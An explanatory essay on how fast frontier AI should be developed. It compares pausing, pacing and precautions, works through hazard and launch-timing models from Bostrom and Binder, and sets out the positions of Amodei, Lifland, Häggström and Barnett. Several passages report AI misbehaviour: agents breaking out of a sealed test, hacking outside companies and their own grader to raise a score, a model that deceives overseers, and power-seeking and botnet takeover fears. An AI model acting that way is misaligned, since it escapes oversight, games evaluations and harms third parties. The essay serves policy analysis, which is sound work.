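# Building AI wisely versus building it quickly: what arguments about timing claim and how to test them

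## What does it mean to build AI wisely rather than quickly?

The debate over the timing of artificial intelligence (AI) is about how fast companies should make AI systems more capable, and who should decide. AI could speed up medicine and science. The same systems could help people attack computer networks or build biological weapons, or could slip out of human control. Many of the people who build the most capable systems believe that their main duty is to build them carefully, and that delay matters only to the extent that it helps them do so. Some critics answer that no careful way of building them exists yet, so development has to wait until one does. Others argue that waiting is more dangerous, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure.

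### How companies build frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Models are the trained systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. A developer's main input is compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of how a regulator might slow a developer down, divides this compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research makes models able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. All three uses draw on the same chips, so deciding how fast to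 develop AI also involves deciding how to divide compute. In the study's full-speed scenario, capability research takes half of the compute and safety research takes 5 percent. Those shares are assumptions and do not describe any particular company.

AI models can do AI research, which sets the field apart from most other industries. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors, though some people reserve the term for the end point of that process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened yet. In the looser sense, it was already well under way. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as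 much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Humans still mostly chose which problems to work on.

In late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and hand parts of them to other agents. A common way to measure their ability is to time how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. According to Anthropic, that length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. A still stronger model managed at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what the testers could measure. More capable agents do not reliably stay within the limits set for them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety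 slowdown* reports that OpenAI disclosed one such case in July 2026, in which some of its agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test and broke out of the sealed test system, got online and broke into the systems of at least two outside companies.

Philosophers took up the question of timing two decades before AI companies did. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He also favoured getting superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early, because it could help with other threats. A year later Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that each second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives. He concluded that a utilitarian who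 counts those lives should still put safety far ahead of speed, because cutting the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom added that speed matters much more to someone who cares only about people who exist anyway. The issue reached a wide public in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In 2026 some AI developers also began to support slowing down. On 4 June Anthropic became the first developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, later spoke of "the need to pace it", and more than 1,200 employees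 of AI companies signed a petition making a similar call. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown in September and a sequel in November, which also disclosed a training delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### Stopping, pausing, pacing and taking precautions

People who argue about "slowing down AI" often have different policies in mind.

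Stopping for good would mean never building AI beyond some level. Hardly anyone in the debate wants this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who come closest, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. How long such a ban would last depends on how hard those conditions are to meet, and the statement's signatories may disagree about that.

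A pause is a period in which capability research stops, but it can be narrow. The pause requested in the 2023 letter applied only to the largest training runs, which a handful of companies could afford. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it did not extend to all AI research or to systems already on the market.

Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) says explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting training.

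A developer can also take precautions while building at full speed. It tests its models, funds safety research and installs safeguards, but doesn't change its schedule for any of this work. From outside, it can look much like a company that paces itself. But when safety work runs late, the full-speed developer releases the next model with whatever safeguards are ready, whereas a company that paces itself delays the release.

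A developer can build AI slowly but carelessly, or quickly but carefully. Suppose one developer takes three years to build a model because its data centre opened late, then releases the model after a weekend of testing. Another trains a comparable model in eight months, tests it at every stage, finds that it deceives its overseers, and scraps it.

The same holds for a deliberate pause. Gan compares two versions. In the first, the developer stops all research and uses all its chips to serve paying customers. In the second, it moves the compute from capability research to safety research, raising safety's share from 5 percent to 55 percent in the scenario. Both delay progress by the same number of months, but the first adds nothing to what anyone knows about making the next model safe.

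### The responsible-timing argument

A responsible-timing argument holds that developers should build advanced AI at the pace that care requires, neither as fast as possible nor never. It rests on four claims, each of which can be true or false:

1. How much danger AI brings depends on how people build it.
2. Developers can turn extra time into safety.
3. They can have that time without a less careful rival taking the lead.
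4. Those who gain the time will use it well, and will stop if the evidence tells them to.

Developers state most confidently the claim that the danger from AI depends on how people build it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. The claim could be wrong in two opposite ways. If the danger is negligible however carelessly people work, there is little reason to go slowly. If disaster is close to certain however carefully they work, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe of superintelligence in any near future, then careful and reckless builders get the same outcome, and the remaining option is not to build.

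Whether extra time makes AI safer may depend on when the delay happens and on what one means by safety. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. The Future of Life Institute's letter proposed using a six-month pause to develop shared safety protocols under outside audit and to set up new regulators able to track large pools of compute. That work doesn't require a powerful model to study, though six months is a short time in which to build a regulator. For technical research, the value of a delay depends on how much each month of work lowers the chance of catastrophe, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured.

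The claim about rivals depends on whether the delay would be longer than the lead, which is the time a leading developer or country could lose before a rival caught up. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute responded to the same worry by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Both statements can be correct, since a lead may be long enough for a six-month pause but too short for a two-year one.

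The last claim is about how developers behave, so technical progress cannot settle it. A developer might gain a year of delay and use it to build products, or it might do the safety research, get an alarming answer and carry on anyway. Competition makes both more likely. According to *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), a race could reduce investment in safety research, make developers less willing to accept delays while engineers install and test methods of control, and discourage methods that use a lot of compute or hamper performance. Pressure from rivals can therefore undo the argument even when the leader has time to spare, because it changes how the leader uses that time. Anthropic addresses this in its requirements for a credible pause, whose terms must settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who judges.

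What someone should support instead depends largely on which part of the argument they reject. A person who thinks care matters but waiting teaches researchers nothing should favour full speed with precautions. A person who thinks time would help, but that a less careful rival would take the lead, has reason to seek rules that bind every developer at once and to oppose slowing down alone. Anyone who accepts all this but distrusts the developers will want somebody outside the companies to have the power to slow or stop development.

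The argument as a whole is also less secure than any one of its parts. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance of being true, supposing that the ones before it are true, ends up giving all four together only about 41 percent. (This is a simplification, because most of the claims come in degrees. Time might buy a little safety, or a lot.)

### How danger adds up

Researchers use hazards to compare a danger that people face all at once with one that they face month after month. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 over a year. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is slightly lower than 12 percent, because the hazard in July applies only if no catastrophe happened from January to June.

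To find the exact figure, cut the year into a great many short slices. The chance of surviving each slice is one minus a very small number, and the product of all those chances approaches e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. The probability of catastrophe is what is left over:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

For H = 0.12, the formula gives a probability of about 11 percent. The gap between the sum H and the probability widens over longer periods. At the same monthly hazard, five years give H = 0.6 and a probability of about 45 percent. Ten years give H = 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the formula converts it to about 70 percent.

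A probability can also be converted into a hazard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a worked example in which humanity has a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The group expects this period to last 18 months at full speed. Gan converts the 75 percent, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, into a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, which averages nearly 8 percent a month. If safety research halved that cumulative hazard, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 50 percent, rather than to 37.5 percent. Halving the hazard and halving the probability give nearly the same result when the danger is low, but when it is high, the claim that a measure "halves the risk" is ambiguous.

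Hazards also differ in whether they grow with time. A state hazard builds up the longer something stays in a given condition, while a step hazard comes from moving to a new condition, however long the move takes. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the distinction appears to originate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compares the decision to launch superintelligence to a heart patient's choice about bypass surgery. Untreated heart disease is a state hazard because the chance of a fatal attack, though small on any one day, adds up for as long as the patient lives with the disease. Surgery is a step hazard because the danger lies in the operation. Delaying it by a month does not in itself make it safer, although a better surgeon might become available in the meantime.

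AI involves state hazards both before and after the step. A world without superintelligence remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a superintelligent system might help to prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this exposure against the danger of switching such a system on. A world that already runs powerful models faces a state hazard from the models themselves, since each month of use gives them more chances to act against their developers' intentions. Estimates of the state hazard depend on what counts as the catastrophe. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. Bostrom's 2026 paper counts each living person's death from age or disease as part of the loss, which makes the harm from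 waiting far greater.

Slowing down therefore adds risk even when no rival exists. In Gan's accounting, pacing spreads the same capability gains over more months, which increases the state hazard but leaves the step hazard unchanged. A pause postpones the step hazard, but the models already in use keep adding to the total. Only what people learn in the extra months can offset this. A method for aligning or inspecting models can lower the hazard of later ones, so a delay reduces the total hazard only if the research done during it removes more hazard than the extra months add.

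## Is the duty to take care, to wait, or to hurry?

People on every side of this argument want the medicine and science that advanced AI could bring, but they disagree about what extra time would do. Dario Amodei thinks another year or two of research, with development slowed but not stopped, could greatly reduce the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think developers have no method that another year or two of work would perfect. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks delay would probably do more harm than good to people now alive.

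### Care first

Amodei counts delay as a loss. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He still wants developers to improve their models more slowly, because he believes that developers' choices largely determine the risk and that good choices take time.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that safeguards and testing affect whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon. He says the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He concludes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

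To support that conclusion, Amodei has to show that care lowers the risk from AI and also that little risk remains after the best care available. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the good outcome and hardly tries to argue for it. He calls Amodei's view the operational excellence theory of alignment, according to which competent work and moderate caution bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The dispute is over whether they would also work on systems far more capable than the people overseeing them.

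Amodei's case for slowing down now, rather than in 2023, depends on how much researchers can learn from the models available at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

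He came to this view recently. In January 2026, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple and authoritarian countries would keep building it regardless. He changed his mind after models began drastically speeding up work on their own successors, from about the summer, and after the July breakout by OpenAI's agents, which also tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

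Those dates imply a steep slowdown. Suppose such a swarm marks the critical level of capability before which he wants the extra year or two. At full speed, that level is six to twelve months away. Stretching twelve months to twenty-four means working at half speed, and stretching six months to thirty means working at a fifth of it. (This is a rough inference, and he may have a later danger in mind.)

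Amodei still rejects stopping, as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. In January he wrote that taking time to build carefully is "in genuine tension with" the need for democracies to stay ahead, in a passage that Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes. His version of care is a compromise between the danger of rushing and the danger of letting authoritarian states get ahead. The more someone fears a rival state, the less time they will think a careful developer can take.

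OpenAI's leaders took a similar position on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The two commitments are compatible as long as someone can find a way to build superintelligence and keep control of it. If nobody can, they put control first, which is a clearer ordering than Amodei offers.

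### Wait first

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Yudkowsky recalls spending several years trying to bring AI about as fast as possible, before recognising that alignment would not happen automatically. The two call the choice between gambling on the benefits now and losing them for good a false dichotomy, because people could take the time to build AI properly and have the benefits later.

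Amodei could accept nearly all of that, but he disagrees with them about whether anyone has a method that works when people apply it carefully. Measuring a dose carefully protects a patient when the drug is proven, but does much less when the drug is untested. If nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system goals that humans can live with, then diligent training leaves the main danger in place, even if it continues for another year.

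Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the safety research. Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, he expects that it would probably require an international agreement. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though he notes that Amodei never says so outright.

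Amodei would keep building, more slowly, while governments try to coordinate. Lifland would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Both men fear a Chinese victory, but they disagree about how many years the safety work needs and what a developer should do while that number is unknown.

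The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of Amodei. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h when the only safe choice is to stop the car. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thinks 85 km/h would have been fairer, because Anthropic promises to wait only 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If six more generations of models separate us from one that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days.

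The 84-day estimate may be too high, because it assumes that each day of waiting delays the end point by a full day. Lifland models the same policy and finds that applying it throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He considers this a useful start. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step and wants the law to require a longer one. But the 84-day estimate and Lifland's estimates are all far shorter than the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

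The fog comparison is incomplete because a parked car is safe, whereas a world that pauses AI development still runs the models it already has, and some developers may not have paused. Pausing also does little good unless understanding of AI improves in the meantime. Amodei's own evidence supports Häggström on this point. If researchers have only begun to learn from today's models, they can keep learning for some time without building stronger ones. Amodei's remaining objections to a pause are then about rivals and lost benefits. He could answer that lessons from today's models may not carry over to much stronger ones, but that would also weaken his case for the extra year or two.

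Häggström has a deeper complaint about how Amodei treats instrumental convergence, the theory behind the fear. According to this theory, an AI system with almost any goal has reason to gather power and resist shutdown, since both help it reach the goal. Amodei wrote in January that people who do not build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often such clean-sounding stories turn out wrong. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this an appeal to authority. He says that if laboratory work has given Amodei grounds for optimism, Amodei should share his reasoning with everyone.

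Amodei's scepticism about clean stories is reasonable, but it applies to his own forecasts too. If nobody can predict from first principles how advanced AI will behave, then he cannot predict that the right choices will make the risk very small. His confidence that a pause is infeasible is open to the same doubt, because it rests on a fairly clean story about how authoritarian governments would respond.

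### When rivals will not wait

Someone can accept the case for waiting and still doubt that one company should stop while others carry on. The blogger Scott Alexander argued this in autumn 2026, against a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out his reasoning. Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances lies in worlds where companies keep competing. He argues that it helps in those worlds to have developers who take alignment seriously, and that urging them to quit would give up that chance. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply that gives his first choice as a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second as a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

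If both fail, Alexander's fallback is for the careful companies to accelerate as fast as they can, use their lead to make the system safe, and release it at the last moment before a less careful rival would beat them. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares this with an openly nationalistic call to win the AI race. He finds Alexander's plan much better intentioned but thinks the two amount to the same thing in practice. Under this plan, a developer's duty of care becomes a duty to hurry. Amodei disowns the plan, saying that Anthropic's strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

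Mowshowitz concedes that a global pause may well fail and that it matters what happens without one. He doesn't claim to know whether alignment is hopeless under competition or only difficult. His case for stopping is that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to go on. He also expects reasonable calls to stop to improve the odds on balance, even if no global pause follows.

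A company could also stop without promising to stay stopped. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a developer that announces a halt to its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. This plan limits what the company can lose, and it may be easier to arrange than a promise to pause once others do. Irving points out that such a promise would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

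Häggström considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever competitors do. But if a rival would reach the same point on the same day, one company's halt delays nothing, so the principle gives it no reason to halt. Häggström and Alexander therefore disagree partly about a factual question, which is whether a leading company that stops also slows down the companies behind it.

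### The case against delay

Barnett disputes the argument for delay that he hears most often in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Bostrom's 2003 paper concluded that lowering the chance of a permanent catastrophe matters far more than reaching the future sooner, and the argument adds that delaying AI lowers that chance. Barnett replies that Bostrom's reasoning fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to have a future, whereas AI systems that displaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If those systems had experiences or preferences, a strict utilitarian would have to count them.

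Barnett thinks anyone who treats the two outcomes as equally bad is valuing the human species for its own sake. Many people do, but utilitarianism does not require it. He accepts there could be a utilitarian case for delay, for example if AI systems turned out not to be conscious, or if misaligned ones would cause immense suffering, but he complains that people rarely make that case. When critics answer that a civilisation of AIs would probably be worth less, he says it might equally be worth more, and nobody has evidence either way.

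The best reply to Barnett accepts his impartiality and his view that we don't know which future would be better. Suppose a future run by AI is equally likely to be worth half as much as a human one or one and a half times as much. On average the two futures tie, as Barnett says. But if people could find out which was better before giving up control, they could hand it over only if the AI future were better. Half the time they would keep a future worth 1, and half the time they would get one worth 1.5, for an average of 1.25. A takeover would remove that option. On Bostrom's arithmetic, a gain of one hundredth of the future's value justifies more than ten million years of delay, so even a modest chance of gaining a quarter would justify a very long wait. The reply does rest on a strong assumption, that humans would one day learn which future is better and then give up control if it were the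 AI one.

Barnett also has an argument that does not depend on the value of AI civilisations. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, delay harms those who die before advanced AI could save them. Suppose AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause. If advanced AI could have saved them all, the pause would cause 680 million deaths, equal to about 8.3 percent of the people now alive, to spare everyone a 1 percent chance of death.

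On those figures, a year's delay would lose about 0.83 percent of the population, so a pause is worth it only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.83 percentage points for each year it lasts. If the total risk is 2 percent, a pause longer than about two and a half years can't be justified, even if it removes the risk completely. But the same arithmetic supports Amodei's view if he is right about research. Two years of delay would lose about 1.7 percent of the population. If that time brought a 10 percent risk down to 5 percent (figures chosen only for illustration), the delay would save about three times as many people as it lost.

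The case for a pause depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, and the size of the risk only limits how large that reduction could be. Barnett therefore uses the wrong quantity when he suggests that acceleration makes sense for people who put the risk below about 15 percent. Someone who puts it at 12 percent and thinks a two-year pause would halve it should want the pause, while someone who puts it at 60 percent and thinks no amount of research would change it would gain only extra time before the catastrophe.

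The loss of 0.83 percent a year is also near the top of the range, at least when measured in lives. It assumes that advanced AI would end death as soon as it arrived and that nothing else would save any of these people in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares list some things that might: gene therapy, cancer vaccines, and narrowly focused AI for medical research. They also recommend preserving the brains of the dying until medicine can restore them, though no way of reviving people exists yet. Their main answer is that delay would lose lives, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". This argument holds if catastrophe is nearly certain. At Barnett's 2 percent, almost all of those people would live, so Barnett's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about the odds of catastrophe.

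Some opposition to hurrying is about consent more than odds. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. No sane passenger would agree. A defender of speed could object that the passengers are ill and the taxi is on its way to hospital, which makes the five minutes worth far more, but the driver would still have to ask them.

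Nobody has asked the world's people whether they accept the danger of building AI. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about the sick and dying, and about the relatives who would share the danger. Häggström makes it against Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing, which also judges delay by the interests of people alive today and does not mention consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority. He doubts that most people would accept even a small chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years, and he objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations. The demand for consent applies to a pause too, since nobody has asked the dying whether they accept a delay. But it is a stronger objection to building AI, because that would add a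 new danger, while a pause leaves people with the old ones.

### What would count as a reason to stop?

If a developer could call any pace wise, the word would mean nothing. Anyone who argues that the duty is to take care should therefore be able to name a finding that would make it wise to stop.

Amodei comes close when, after saying he believes it is possible to build AI safely, he adds in a parenthesis, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attaches no test to this promise. Read literally, it would not oblige Anthropic to stop even if Amodei came to agree completely with Yudkowsky and Soares, because they also believe that people could build superintelligence safely one day, given enough time. He may mean something stronger, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely in the time it has. That would be a real commitment, and we could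 test it against evidence, such as whether alignment methods keep failing on each stronger model after a year of work at a slower pace.

His record in 2026 counts in his favour here, because it shows that his view of the right pace responds to evidence. Between January and September he went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to demanding one, and he named the events that persuaded him. But he has not named the event that would persuade him to call for a stop.

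OpenAI's condition is closer to being checkable. The company proposes that developers pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have enough safeguards, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers can test monitoring, for instance by having a model attempt something forbidden and seeing whether the overseers notice. But as Constantin points out, OpenAI's statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes a post in which Altman wrote that the limits can increase as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow.

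A rule that waits for visible danger may also act too late. *Stop AI Now* argues that nobody knows at what point AI becomes disastrous, so people may not recognize that point in time to stop, and that progress in AI has repeatedly surprised the people who work on it. Amodei's fear about the botnet illustrates the problem. If developers stop only after an AI takes over the internet, the damage has already begun. A useful rule would have to make them stop earlier, when they can no longer show that they understand and control what they have built.

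People who want to wait already put the burden of proof on those who would build AI to show that it is safe. Lifland wants to prevent AI that threatens humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, by Häggström, lists a moratorium among the few ways out, either an indefinite one or one that ends only when there are guarantees of safety. If the evidence were inconclusive, both would stop, whereas Amodei would continue at a slower pace.

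Their conditions also need to be more specific. Engineers can rarely guarantee anything about a complicated system, so demanding guarantees could turn a pause into a permanent ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't want. Lifland's "high confidence" is easier to meet, but people would still have to agree on how high it must be and who must have it. Barnett, on the other side, says delay would be rational for someone who thought extinction likely, and suggests a probability above 50 percent.

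## How long would it be worth waiting for safer AI?

Barnett's arithmetic compares one particular pause with no pause. Other researchers have built models to find the best launch date. In these heavily simplified models, a single decision-maker launches a superintelligent system on a single day, the launch either succeeds permanently or kills everyone, and each year of waiting makes success more likely. Waiting also has downsides, and the models differ mainly in which ones they count.

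### If only humanity's survival counts

In Binder's 2021 model, the only outcome that matters is whether humanity survives. Until somebody launches the AI, humanity faces a hazard h of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war. A successful launch ends that hazard. Humanity's overall chance of survival is its chance of surviving the wait multiplied by its chance of surviving the launch.

Suppose h is 0.1 percent a year, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk. When the launch risk is 20 percent, another year of research raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. That is an improvement of 2.5 percent, for a 0.1 percent chance of extinction in the meantime, so waiting is clearly better. When the launch risk has fallen to 1 percent, another year raises the chance of success only from 99 to 99.1 percent. The gain now roughly equals the cost, and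 it is time to launch. In general, the best moment comes when the launch risk has fallen to

h / (h + k)

where k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. (A k of 0.1 means that the risk falls by about a tenth each year.) One consequence is that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, as long as h stays above some fixed minimum. Endless waiting would make extinction certain.

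Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year. With k still at 0.1, the formula gives that government a risk threshold of about 9 percent for launching AI, compared with 1 percent for humanity as a whole. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger. If the technique cut the risk from launching AI from 12 percent to 6, the government would have a reason to launch while the risk was still six times humanity's threshold. But if the risk was going to fall gradually to 9 percent anyway, the government would have launched at 9 percent, and the technique would have made things safer.

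### If only people alive today count

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and measures outcomes by how long existing people can expect to live. He begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. A person who faced that rate for good would live for about 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

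(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The general condition replaces the two lifespans with yearly death rates, m0 before the launch and m1 after it, and adds weights for the quality of life, q0 before and q1 after:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The limit depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve life. If it added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the formula would give a limit of 33 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

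All of these limits compare launching today with never launching, but people could also launch later, once the risk has fallen.

### Finding the best date

Bostrom's timing model keeps the same death rates, m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400, and lets the launch risk fall from its starting value P0 at a steady rate:

P(t) = P0 × e^(−kt)

To find the best date, compare launching now with launching slightly later. During the delay, people die at the rate m0. Each of them loses a chance of 1 − P of living another 1/m1 years, so delay costs m0 × (1 − P)/m1 years of life per person per year. Delay also has two benefits. Each year that people wait is a year they live through, which counts as 1. And the launch risk falls by kP a year, which is worth kP/m1, because everyone still alive gets a better chance of the long life. At the best date the cost equals the benefits:

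m0 × (1 − P)/m1 = 1 + kP/m1

Multiplying by m1 and solving for P gives the launch risk at which waiting stops paying:

P* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

The wait is the time the risk takes to fall from P0 to P*, which is ln(P0/P*)/k, where ln is the natural logarithm. If P0 is already below P*, the best date is today.

If the starting risk is 50 percent and k = 0.2, research removes about 18 percent of the remaining risk each year. P* is then 0.0243/0.225, or 10.8 percent, and the risk takes about 7.7 years to fall to that level. Launching today would give existing people 700 years of expected life, half of the 1,400 they could expect after a successful launch. Waiting 7.7 years raises that to about 1,040 years, even though about 17 percent of them die before the launch in this model.

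If research is ten times slower (k = 0.02), P* rises to 54 percent, which is above the starting risk, so the best date is today. If research is ten times faster (k = 2), P* is 1.2 percent and the wait is about 1.9 years.

Safety progress favours an early launch if it is very slow, because people die during the wait and the survivors face nearly the same danger, or if it is very fast, because the safety work is soon done. Progress in between justifies the longest delays, because it is fast enough to be worth waiting for but still takes a while. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a constant rate, the longest justified wait is about 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

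These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which would be about 200 million deaths. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to about 62 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the population. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, which makes a short delay look more costly than it is. With a death rate near 0.8 percent, the 7.7-year wait becomes 12 or 13 years. (It would be slightly over 13 if the people waiting did not also get older.)

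### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their own futures.

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. Most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing at that rate, and a successful launch is worth only about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary life, instead of 35 times. With less to gain from a launch, people should be less willing to risk the life they already have, so discounting lengthens the wait.

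Life after a successful launch might also be better, with no disease and far more wealth. That is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point, because the better the future is, the more people lose if the launch fails. With k = 0.2 and the same discount rate, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above about 22 percent, so someone starting from a 50 percent risk would still wait about four years.

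A large enough improvement in quality of life reverses the effect of discounting. If AI would add years of life but make them no better than life now, impatient people have little reason to risk a launch, because those extra years are far off. But if life would be much better after the launch, impatient people want to launch sooner so that the improvement starts sooner.

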